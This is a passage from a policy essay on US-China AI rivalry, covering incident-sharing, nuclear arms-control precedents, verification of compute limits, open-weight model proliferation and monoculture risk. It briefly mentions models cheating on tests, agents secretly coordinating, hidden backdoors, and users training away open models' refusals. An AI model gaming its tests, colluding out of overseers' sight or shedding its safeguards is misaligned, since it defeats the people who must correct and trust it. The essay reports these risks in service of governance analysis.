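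Cross-border warnings depend on what each country collects at home, and most collect little. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Only six countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

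Sixteen of the 24 governments had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, and 14 had them for taking part in international bodies. Governments are therefore much better prepared for both than for telling each other what went wrong.

The assessment is useful, but the researchers graded countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and did not question governments, so they may have missed confidential arrangements. They also excluded military AI. Most of the missing systems are domestic, so a better relationship between Washington and Beijing would not create them.

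### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The best precedent for sharing lessons comes from nuclear power. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members send engineers to review each other's plants and exchange reports of faults and near misses. They keep the reviews confidential, so a plant manager can admit a mistake without making it public.

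Chernobyl also shows that warnings can fail to spread within one bloc. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. The Soviet nuclear industry did not fix the design, and the operators at Chernobyl ran their reactor without understanding the danger, even though the two plants had the same government, designers and language.

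Western power stations used different reactors, so the repair to Soviet control rods after Chernobyl was no use to them. They could still use the advice not to switch off safety systems to finish a test, to train operators properly and to let junior staff raise doubts. Lessons from AI incidents probably divide in a similar way. A bug in Huawei's CANN software has little relevance to Nvidia's CUDA, but a model that cheats on its tests is a warning to anyone who trains models by similar methods.

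Nuclear operators could share warnings through WANO more easily than AI companies can, because a power station in Ukraine doesn't compete with one in France, whereas OpenAI and Moonshot sell to the same customers. AI companies may still come to believe that an accident at any one of them would turn the public against them all, though it took the Chernobyl disaster to persuade nuclear operators of this.

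### Locks for nuclear weapons

Governments have also helped a rival make its weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know about its work on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons even though it wanted the Soviet arsenal to be weak.

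In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether rivals share nuclear safety technology depends on the technology as well as the politics. One side can convey a simple safety idea in a speech or a conversation, but complex devices require engineers from both sides to work together closely, which takes trust and may expose secrets about the weapons. When Chinese scientists asked in the 1990s for help with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, Washington refused.

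The Soviet case is encouraging for a world of separate AI stacks, because the United States and the Soviet Union built their nuclear weapons independently and the idea of a coded lock was still useful to both. Simple AI practices, such as how to isolate a test machine or spot agents that are secretly coordinating, could spread the same way. Tools for detecting deception inside a model would be harder to share, since using them may require access to the model and some knowledge of its training.

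A serious objection to this kind of help is that a safer weapon is easier to deploy, and a laboratory that can control its models better may release stronger ones sooner. Whether the help is worthwhile depends on whether the helper fears a rival's accident more than the rival's success. That was easier to judge for nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union already had in large numbers, than it is for AI systems that neither bloc has built yet.

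### China's rule on software flaws

A domestic reporting rule can block warnings to other countries, as an example from software shows. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also forbids people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

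That exception is important because it lets a Chinese researcher warn an American company about a flaw in its product. But the company's other customers and foreign security agencies have to wait to learn of it. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in an Atlantic Council report, *Sleight of Hand*, that the ministry's system also passes flaws to bodies connected with Chinese intelligence. American agencies face a similar temptation, and keep some flaws secret for their own use.

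An early test came within three months. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains the tool. Apache could then start work on a fix that protected both Chinese and American companies. In December the ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

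The lesson from Log4j applied to both blocs because both ran the same code. Open-source AI tools are in a similar position today, as are the open-weight models that companies in many countries build on. If Chinese officials apply the 2021 rule to those products, an engineer in Hangzhou who finds a dangerous flaw in one will have to consider Alibaba's punishment before telling anyone abroad other than the product's maintainers.

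## Agreements between a few blocs or among many states

Two blocs that race because neither dares to slow down alone could slow down together under an agreement that, for example, bans training models above a certain size or releasing any model before it passes shared tests. The split may prevent such an agreement, since each bloc distrusts the other's institutions and suspects that any limit is a way to hold it back. But some people think the split makes agreement easier, because a treaty among 193 countries takes years and often commits them to little, whereas in a world of two or three blocs only two or three leaders have to agree.

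### Why small groups find agreement easier

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As a group grows, each contributor gets a smaller share of the benefit, so free riding becomes more tempting, and the group becomes harder to organise. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied this to states in 1985. He argued that having more states makes it harder to find common interests, easier to cheat unnoticed and harder to punish cheats. In a treaty between two states, either can respond to a breach by resuming whatever the treaty banned. Among twenty, a state that retaliates this way also harms the eighteen that kept their word. Oye added that leaving states out usually makes the deal less valuable.

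The economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which treaties can last when no world government enforces them. In Barrett's analysis, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose there are ten identical states. Each state that holds back a dangerous technology loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a gain of 2. No state holds back alone, because it would lose 3 overall. If three states hold back together, each gains 6 and loses 5, so a treaty of three is worth signing. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing and would give up, so none of the three wants to leave. But a fourth state gains 6 by staying outside and only 3 by joining. The treaty stops at three members, each 1 better off, although each of the ten states would be 15 better off if they all held back.

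The ten states could instead form two blocs of five, each with a leader who decides for all five and cares about them equally. A bloc that holds back loses 25, but its members gain 50, so both blocs would hold back even without a treaty. Real leaders care much less about their allies, but the example shows how merging parties can solve a problem that a treaty could not.

In 2009 Moisés Naím, then editor of Foreign Policy, called the practical version of this idea "minilateralism". He argued that governments should gather the smallest number of countries whose agreement would make the largest difference. For frontier AI, that number appears to be two.

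However, an agreement would have two parties even without the split. American and Chinese companies would probably build the strongest models in an open market too, because talent, money and chips are concentrated there. The split helps only if it brings other possible developers under the control of one of the two leaders. A "third stack" built by middle powers would add a party.

### Two parties and their missiles

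The United States and the Soviet Union came close to the ideal two-party case. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

No other country had an arsenal near the size of the American or Soviet one, and each superpower could mostly get its allies to cooperate. Moscow objected to West Germany's Pershing missiles, whose warheads the Americans held, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers carried out their treaty. Britain and France refused to include their nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union eventually stopped insisting that they do so.

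The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bound the United States and Russia but not China, which was free to build the missiles the other two had given up. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would have broken the treaty if China had signed it. The United States left in 2019, mainly complaining that Russia had cheated, but American officials also cited China's missiles.

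The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, expired in February 2026. President Trump wants a replacement that includes China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept limits. The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

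Two parties were enough for nuclear arms control only while their arsenals dwarfed everyone else's. China took decades to become a problem for American and Russian negotiators, but a country with money and chips could probably catch up much faster in AI. China is behind in AI too, though by months, so any limit Beijing signed now would tend to keep it in second place.

### Binding a bloc

A deal between leaders works only if they can make their own companies obey. The June directive showed that Washington can make a company withdraw a model almost at once, and the Alibaba case showed that Beijing can punish a company that doesn't put Beijing first. Keeping a promise for decades is harder. A US treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president can abandon it, as happened with the INF Treaty.

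Allies matter less for now because few could train a frontier model. Pax Silica imposes no treaty obligations, so if a member built such a model, Washington would have to rely on pressure, mainly over chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale that South Korea's AI law singles out, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months at 40% of their peak speed. Several governments could buy or rent that many chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building far more capacity.

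Open-weight models also let developers outside any agreement build on systems that others have already paid to train. A deal between two countries might therefore cover nearly all dangerous development today but much less in five years.

### Checking an AI agreement

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its word. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each would declare its large data centres and the chips in them. The other would look for undeclared data centres with satellites, electricity records and spies, and send inspectors to count chips at the declared sites.

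Establishing what the chips have been used for is much harder, because they can either train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record snapshots of the model they are training. A developer would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

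Satellites can't do this as they did for missile silos. The 32,000 chips in the example above would draw about 45 megawatts, less than 0.2% of China's data centre capacity at the end of 2025. A developer could also spread a run over several sites.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors could learn about the security systems and hardware weaknesses of a host country's data centres. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knew how much the others could see. AI inspections could likewise be limited to confirming agreed facts, such as the number of chips.

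Separate chip supply chains make most of this harder. When Chinese laboratories relied on Nvidia, American officials could use its sales records to roughly count the laboratories' chips, apart from smuggled ones. There is no such record for Huawei's chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own chip stack. Three days before the leaders' Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. If those firms do the same work at home, outsiders will see less of it.

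Neither side is likely to trust a meter that the other has built into a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Bucknall and colleagues point out that if the two countries designed a meter together, one country could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. They suggest publishing the design and paying people to find flaws. They also note that some proposed devices would work with any make of chip. Such devices would suit a world with two chip industries, but research on them is at an early stage.

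The split might help with verification in one respect. Today a full Chinese declaration would expose chips that firms had obtained in breach of American export controls, and Washington could use the list to tighten those controls. China would have less to lose by declaring its chips if it made them all itself. But Bessent estimates that this is years away, and the delay matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's models of firms in a race, restraint can collapse if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped.

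### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and China agreed to start an official AI dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" as the seventh of eight items.

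The American list calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Neither list mentions a limit on AI development or a way to check compliance with one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The lists also set up the incident channel, the most concrete result so far.

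The Shenzhen meeting in November produced more talk and less text.

| Subject | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Written, in two separate lists |
| A human role in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, 20 November | Television interview |
| AI always under human control | Xi, 19 November | His own remarks, as China reported them |
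| Regulation could hamper innovation | Trump, 19 November | His own remarks |

Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." These promises differ, because a drone that picks its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither promise. It reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, and records no reply from Trump. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would also be very hard to verify, since a military could remove the human from a system by changing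 its software.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower than Bessent's version of the new one, but both governments included it in their official accounts.

A dispute over tariffs or chips could end the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry treats the dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

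### Forums open to many states

China has focused on larger groups. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before its founding, emphasizing common standards and sharing technology with developing countries. The United States did not join, and its pressure on partner countries to stay out might leave the US and China each representing a more clearly defined bloc. But neither country's group can set a limit that applies to both countries.

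The United Nations is the only one of these forums that includes both the United States and China. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Neither body deals with military AI. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't make rules, but the United States still voted against appointing its members.

The panel could still make a smaller deal easier by giving both blocs the same description of the danger. In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten played for real money and had to pool enough to avoid a disaster. They usually succeeded when they knew how much was enough, and almost always failed when the threshold was uncertain. Nobody knows what the threshold is for AI, and at present American and Chinese officials would probably not believe each other's estimates.

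Britain is seeking an agreement among a middle-sized group of states. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no text, and no country has signed it. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so its membership is close to what Naím had in mind. But Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and at Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

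The split therefore only partly explains American resistance to global rules. Kratsios objects to a "globalist scheme of control", which would presumably include one run by allies, so a friendlier China would not remove his objection.

### Safety in parallel

Some researchers propose a less ambitious approach. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes one called "AI safety in parallel." Each government would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The two would also meet to share ways of detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities and learn what precautions the other is taking.

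Sheehan thinks American officials can't simply trust a Chinese claim to take a risk seriously, but that after hours of discussion they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about it. Without that knowledge, each government will assume its rival is ignoring safety and will race harder. Sheehan also argues that China must not use the dialogue to trade safety for chips, because a government that tests its models only as a favour to someone else will do it badly. Such a bargain is harder to avoid when the talks are part of a trade negotiation.

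There is some evidence that China has its own reasons to want shared practices on misuse and cyberattacks. A contributor to a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes a fear in Beijing that American firms will develop powerful hacking systems and deny them to China while Chinese telecoms and logistics remain exposed. The contributor expects China to speed up its own work on AI agents at the same time.

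Even limited sharing could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers: cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. Of the four areas of work they examine, verification research and writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, look less risky. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, though governments may push for standards that favour their own companies. Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers provided for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Joint testing is also riskier, especially for biological or nuclear weapons risks, because the tests themselves contain secrets.

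This ranking covers risks but not benefits. Sheehan thinks shared approaches to testing models, for example for the ability to design new pathogens, are among the most valuable things the talks could produce. So the most useful area may be one of the less safe ones to discuss. Sheehan would weigh each technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability, and would want even an adversary to have one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Those figures are illustrative, and officials would often have to guess at the real ones. If the details were too risky to share, officials could discuss general methods instead.

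### When the danger needs a joint limit

Parallel safety can reduce risk only so far. If each side does only what is worth doing regardless of the other, it will test its models and guard their weights, but it won't stop training stronger ones, because stopping makes sense only if the rival stops too. If the danger comes from building stronger models before anyone can control them, better tests in both countries will not remove it.

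In the earlier two-bloc example, if shared methods cut each independent bloc's chance of failure by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, the weakest-link risk would fall from 9.75% to about 7.8%. That would be a large benefit from a few meetings, but the risk would still be higher than the 5% of a single stack. The benefit would shrink if safer models encouraged both sides to move faster.

Sheehan accepts that this approach may not be enough and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly. The best argument for starting this way is that no binding limit is available now, and any such limit would need verification methods that both sides had helped develop. Threats might restrain a rival without an agreement, but they could lead to war.

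Technical work rescued a stalled agreement during the Cold War. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite. The treaty took effect in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. Many AI developers expect systems far beyond today's within a few years, so American and Chinese engineers would have to begin such work well before either government wanted a limit.

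## Open-weight models and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Another argument against splitting AI into rival blocs is that it increases the number of developers able to release models with dangerous capabilities to the public. A trailing bloc can win users and influence by giving its models away, and each state that insists on its own model adds a developer that may misjudge a release. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could limit what their companies train next, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A single bad release can lead to catastrophe when safety depends on the least careful developer, as it does with engineered pathogens.

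### Why a trailing bloc gives its models away

A company with the best model can keep it on its own servers and charge for every use, so it has more to lose by publishing the model than a company with the second-best one. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes what Chinese developers gain from publishing. Start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success that an open release attracts investors and staff. Foreign firms that build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. American export controls also leave Chinese companies short of chips, so a company that can't serve all its users while training its next model can let them run the current one themselves.

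In *Red Lines* (2026), CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of highly capable models. Low prices help these models spread too.

The Chinese state gains influence from the spread of Chinese open models and has encouraged it. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged that state support contributed substantially to the models' success but was not the only cause. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

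### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each publish a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that such a group acts too often even if all its members care only about the common good.

Suppose five developers, working independently, have each built a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one harmful release is about 41%. That chance is 19% with two developers and about 65% with ten. This is the formula for weakest-link risk, with developers in place of blocs.

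Someone may take a harmful action even if nobody is reckless. Bostrom and colleagues give each agent an estimate equal to the action's true value plus a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly sees a benefit 16% of the time. Among five agents, at least one does so 58% of the time. The group's average estimate may be about right, but the highest one determines what happens. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few would do little harm.

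Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, an agent deciding alone should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. Agents could also defer to a shared authority, but rival blocs don't have one.

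AI companies fit the model of the unilateralist's curse imperfectly. They read the same research, so their errors are not independent, and a developer that sees its competitors holding back can take that as a warning. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, agents who learn from each other's restraint suffer less from the curse. But companies also want users and revenue, so they may release an AI model despite their own doubts.

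A government can block a release that a developer has decided to make. Webster is confident that Beijing could have stopped any of the recent Chinese releases. If a government blocked half of the harmful releases its five developers would otherwise make, the 41% in the example would fall to 23%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, quoting Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Having more developers also makes a beneficial release more likely. With open weights, though, a developer who wrongly withholds a good model can still publish it later, while one who releases a harmful model can never take it back.

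### A lag of a few months

The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on how close open models come to the best closed ones. The best public estimate for hacking is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026. It found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

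The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step network attack that the institutes later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attempt at the attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

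The institute tested only hacking, and it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. But it also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Kimi K3 came out three months after those models and did not match them.

The lag between closed and open-weight models may be shorter in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work. The leading Chinese open models did about as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 after concluding that the release could add new biological risk.

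AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" because a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or fix a safeguard in every copy. A user with the weights can often train away the model's refusals and run it unmonitored. Platforms such as Hugging Face can hinder casual misusers by taking a model down, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but existing copies remain.

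Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open protein models, but that further training might undo it.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark writes that most AI safety policy ideas rely on a few companies being able to control access to their models, and that publishing models as strong as Kimi K3 would completely change this. Clark works for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the point holds regardless.

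### Few national models come close

States seeking their own AI have so far produced few new developers with dangerous models to release. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They conclude that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, while the rest can realistically control how they run and adapt models.

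According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a commentary on an index of national projects, the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China is the French company Mistral. So at most one sovereign model outside those two countries is near the frontier, and that is on a generous count. Six projects in the index, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, are built wholly or partly on Mistral's models. A Bulgarian model adapted from a French one adds little danger beyond what the French model already posed.

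Most governments do not seem to be aiming much higher. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers found that domestic efforts tend to focus on cheaper models that suit local languages and neglected markets. Many governments have not yet worked out which tasks need a frontier model and which need only a "good enough" one.

This could change if the leading states keep cutting others off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June directive to American control of GPS. The United States kept the power to deny the signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A state that built a near-frontier model for similar reasons would probably trail the leaders, and would then have the same motive as Chinese companies to release its weights.

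### Restriction or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that trying to confine dangerous abilities to a few developers is a mistake. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They consider these policies unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up.

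They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep the most capable models secure, one theft, leak or failed safeguard exposes a society that has not prepared. Nonproliferation would also leave fewer researchers with the deep access they need to find a model's flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep working. For hacking, that means finding and fixing flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whichever bloc a model came from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that programs have been finding software flaws for years at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download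 these programs, and they came to be used mainly for defence.

Open-weight models can matter most to defenders who can't pay for closed models or whom another government has cut off from them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. Even a well-known technology company, Hugging Face, needed open models to fend off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the defenders ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines after commercial models refused to help.

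Commey's model shows when withholding an AI system backfires. Its baseline assumes that a well-resourced adversary takes about 13 months on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, for example by stealing it or using a rival's, while an ordinary defender takes about 17. After a year, the adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender 50%, so publication would help the average defender more than the adversary. But publication also arms casual attackers, who would not otherwise have obtained a comparable system. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from closed access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions.

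The same model can be used to estimate how much the lag that AISI measured helps defenders. Suppose a bank with early access to a closed model needs three months on average to strengthen its defences, and a hospital needs a year. If an equivalent open model appears after ten months, the bank has about an 80% chance of being ready before either that model or a capable adversary's substitute appears. The hospital's chance is 41%. If the lag is only four months, these chances fall to 65% and 25%. Restriction mostly helps organisations that can move quickly, and the others need help with their defences whether or not models are restricted.

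Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hacking, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it. The argument is weaker for pathogens, because a model that helps design a virus does not quickly provide a vaccine, and the screening they recommend is far from complete. They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also accept that promoting open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone builds one. People who expect such a system soon therefore have reason to reject the promotion of open releases while keeping the rest of the programme.

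### How much the split adds

Companies would publish weights even without rival blocs. Meta was one of the first to do so, and OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that even a leading developer may publish the weights of a weaker model. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the US government first put the weights of advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, but exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks. The government later withdrew the rule. In the summer of 2026, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies urged Washington not to restrict Chinese open models, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Conviction is also a motive, since many engineers believe that open models speed up research and let outsiders check them.

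The split strengthens some of the motives for releasing open-weight models. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to serve users themselves, Beijing values the influence that open models bring, and foreign customers want models that Washington can't switch off. Commerce would have spread these models anyway, so the split probably adds modestly to the spread that an open market would have produced. It adds much more compared with a single AI stack under one state, because that state could forbid open releases altogether, though it might choose not to. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, Washington was limiting government purchases of Chinese models and supporting American open ones.

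Rivalry has also begun to work against the spread of open-weight models. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies could then sell access to their best models abroad while keeping the weights at home. This would deepen the split in access and slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

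DeepSeek set its own limits on 3 December, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open model in an area can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats it needs approval from an ethics committee, and one that reaches the level of the leading closed models must also show a safety margin. DeepSeek will test models without its server-side filters, because those filters are not released with the weights.

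This is an improvement, but the lower threshold rises whenever any developer, American or Chinese, publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek can then release models up to the new threshold under standard procedures. One company's misjudged release would therefore make the next one easier to approve.

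## The case for diversity as protection against a common failure

More developers mean more chances of a dangerous release, but they also keep the world from depending on any one developer's system. People who see a safety benefit in separate national models usually argue from the second effect. When many people rely on one system, a single fault or attack can hit all of them at once. Systems built separately have different flaws, so, on this argument, no single flaw could bring down a world with several national models. Computer scientists call reliance on one system, or on systems so alike that they fail together, a monoculture.

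People who use the same AI system are clearly exposed to the same flaws. The argument for diversity is weaker where it assumes that separately built systems have different flaws and that people whose system has failed can switch to another.

### From maize to Windows

In 1970 a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Farmers had planted many varieties from many seed companies, but roughly four-fifths of the crop had the same cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside its nucleus. Breeders liked this cytoplasm because it saved them from removing the plants' tassels by hand, but it also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Buying from different companies had given farmers much less protection than they thought. The industry recovered quickly because breeders still had the older lines.

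*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the comparison with farming to Microsoft, whose Windows operating system then had about 94% of the American consumer market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because nearly every machine they reached had the same weaknesses. Geer and colleagues argued that a spare computer helps when the main one breaks down at random, but if both run the same software, the same attack disables both. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or critical industry.

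The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported the antitrust case against Microsoft, published the report. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after it came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack that worked on one machine might fail on the next. A single supplier can therefore add some variety to its product even without a rival.

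Slammer also shows an advantage of monoculture. Six months before the worm struck, Microsoft had released a single patch that would have protected every vulnerable machine. With ten operating systems, engineers would have had ten sets of flaws to find and fix.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Blights and worms suggest that a good shared system works better under normal conditions but fails worse in a crisis. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can do worse even under normal conditions.

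In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on the same list, with the same errors, that the first firm used. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it chooses from a ranking whose errors are unrelated to the algorithm's.

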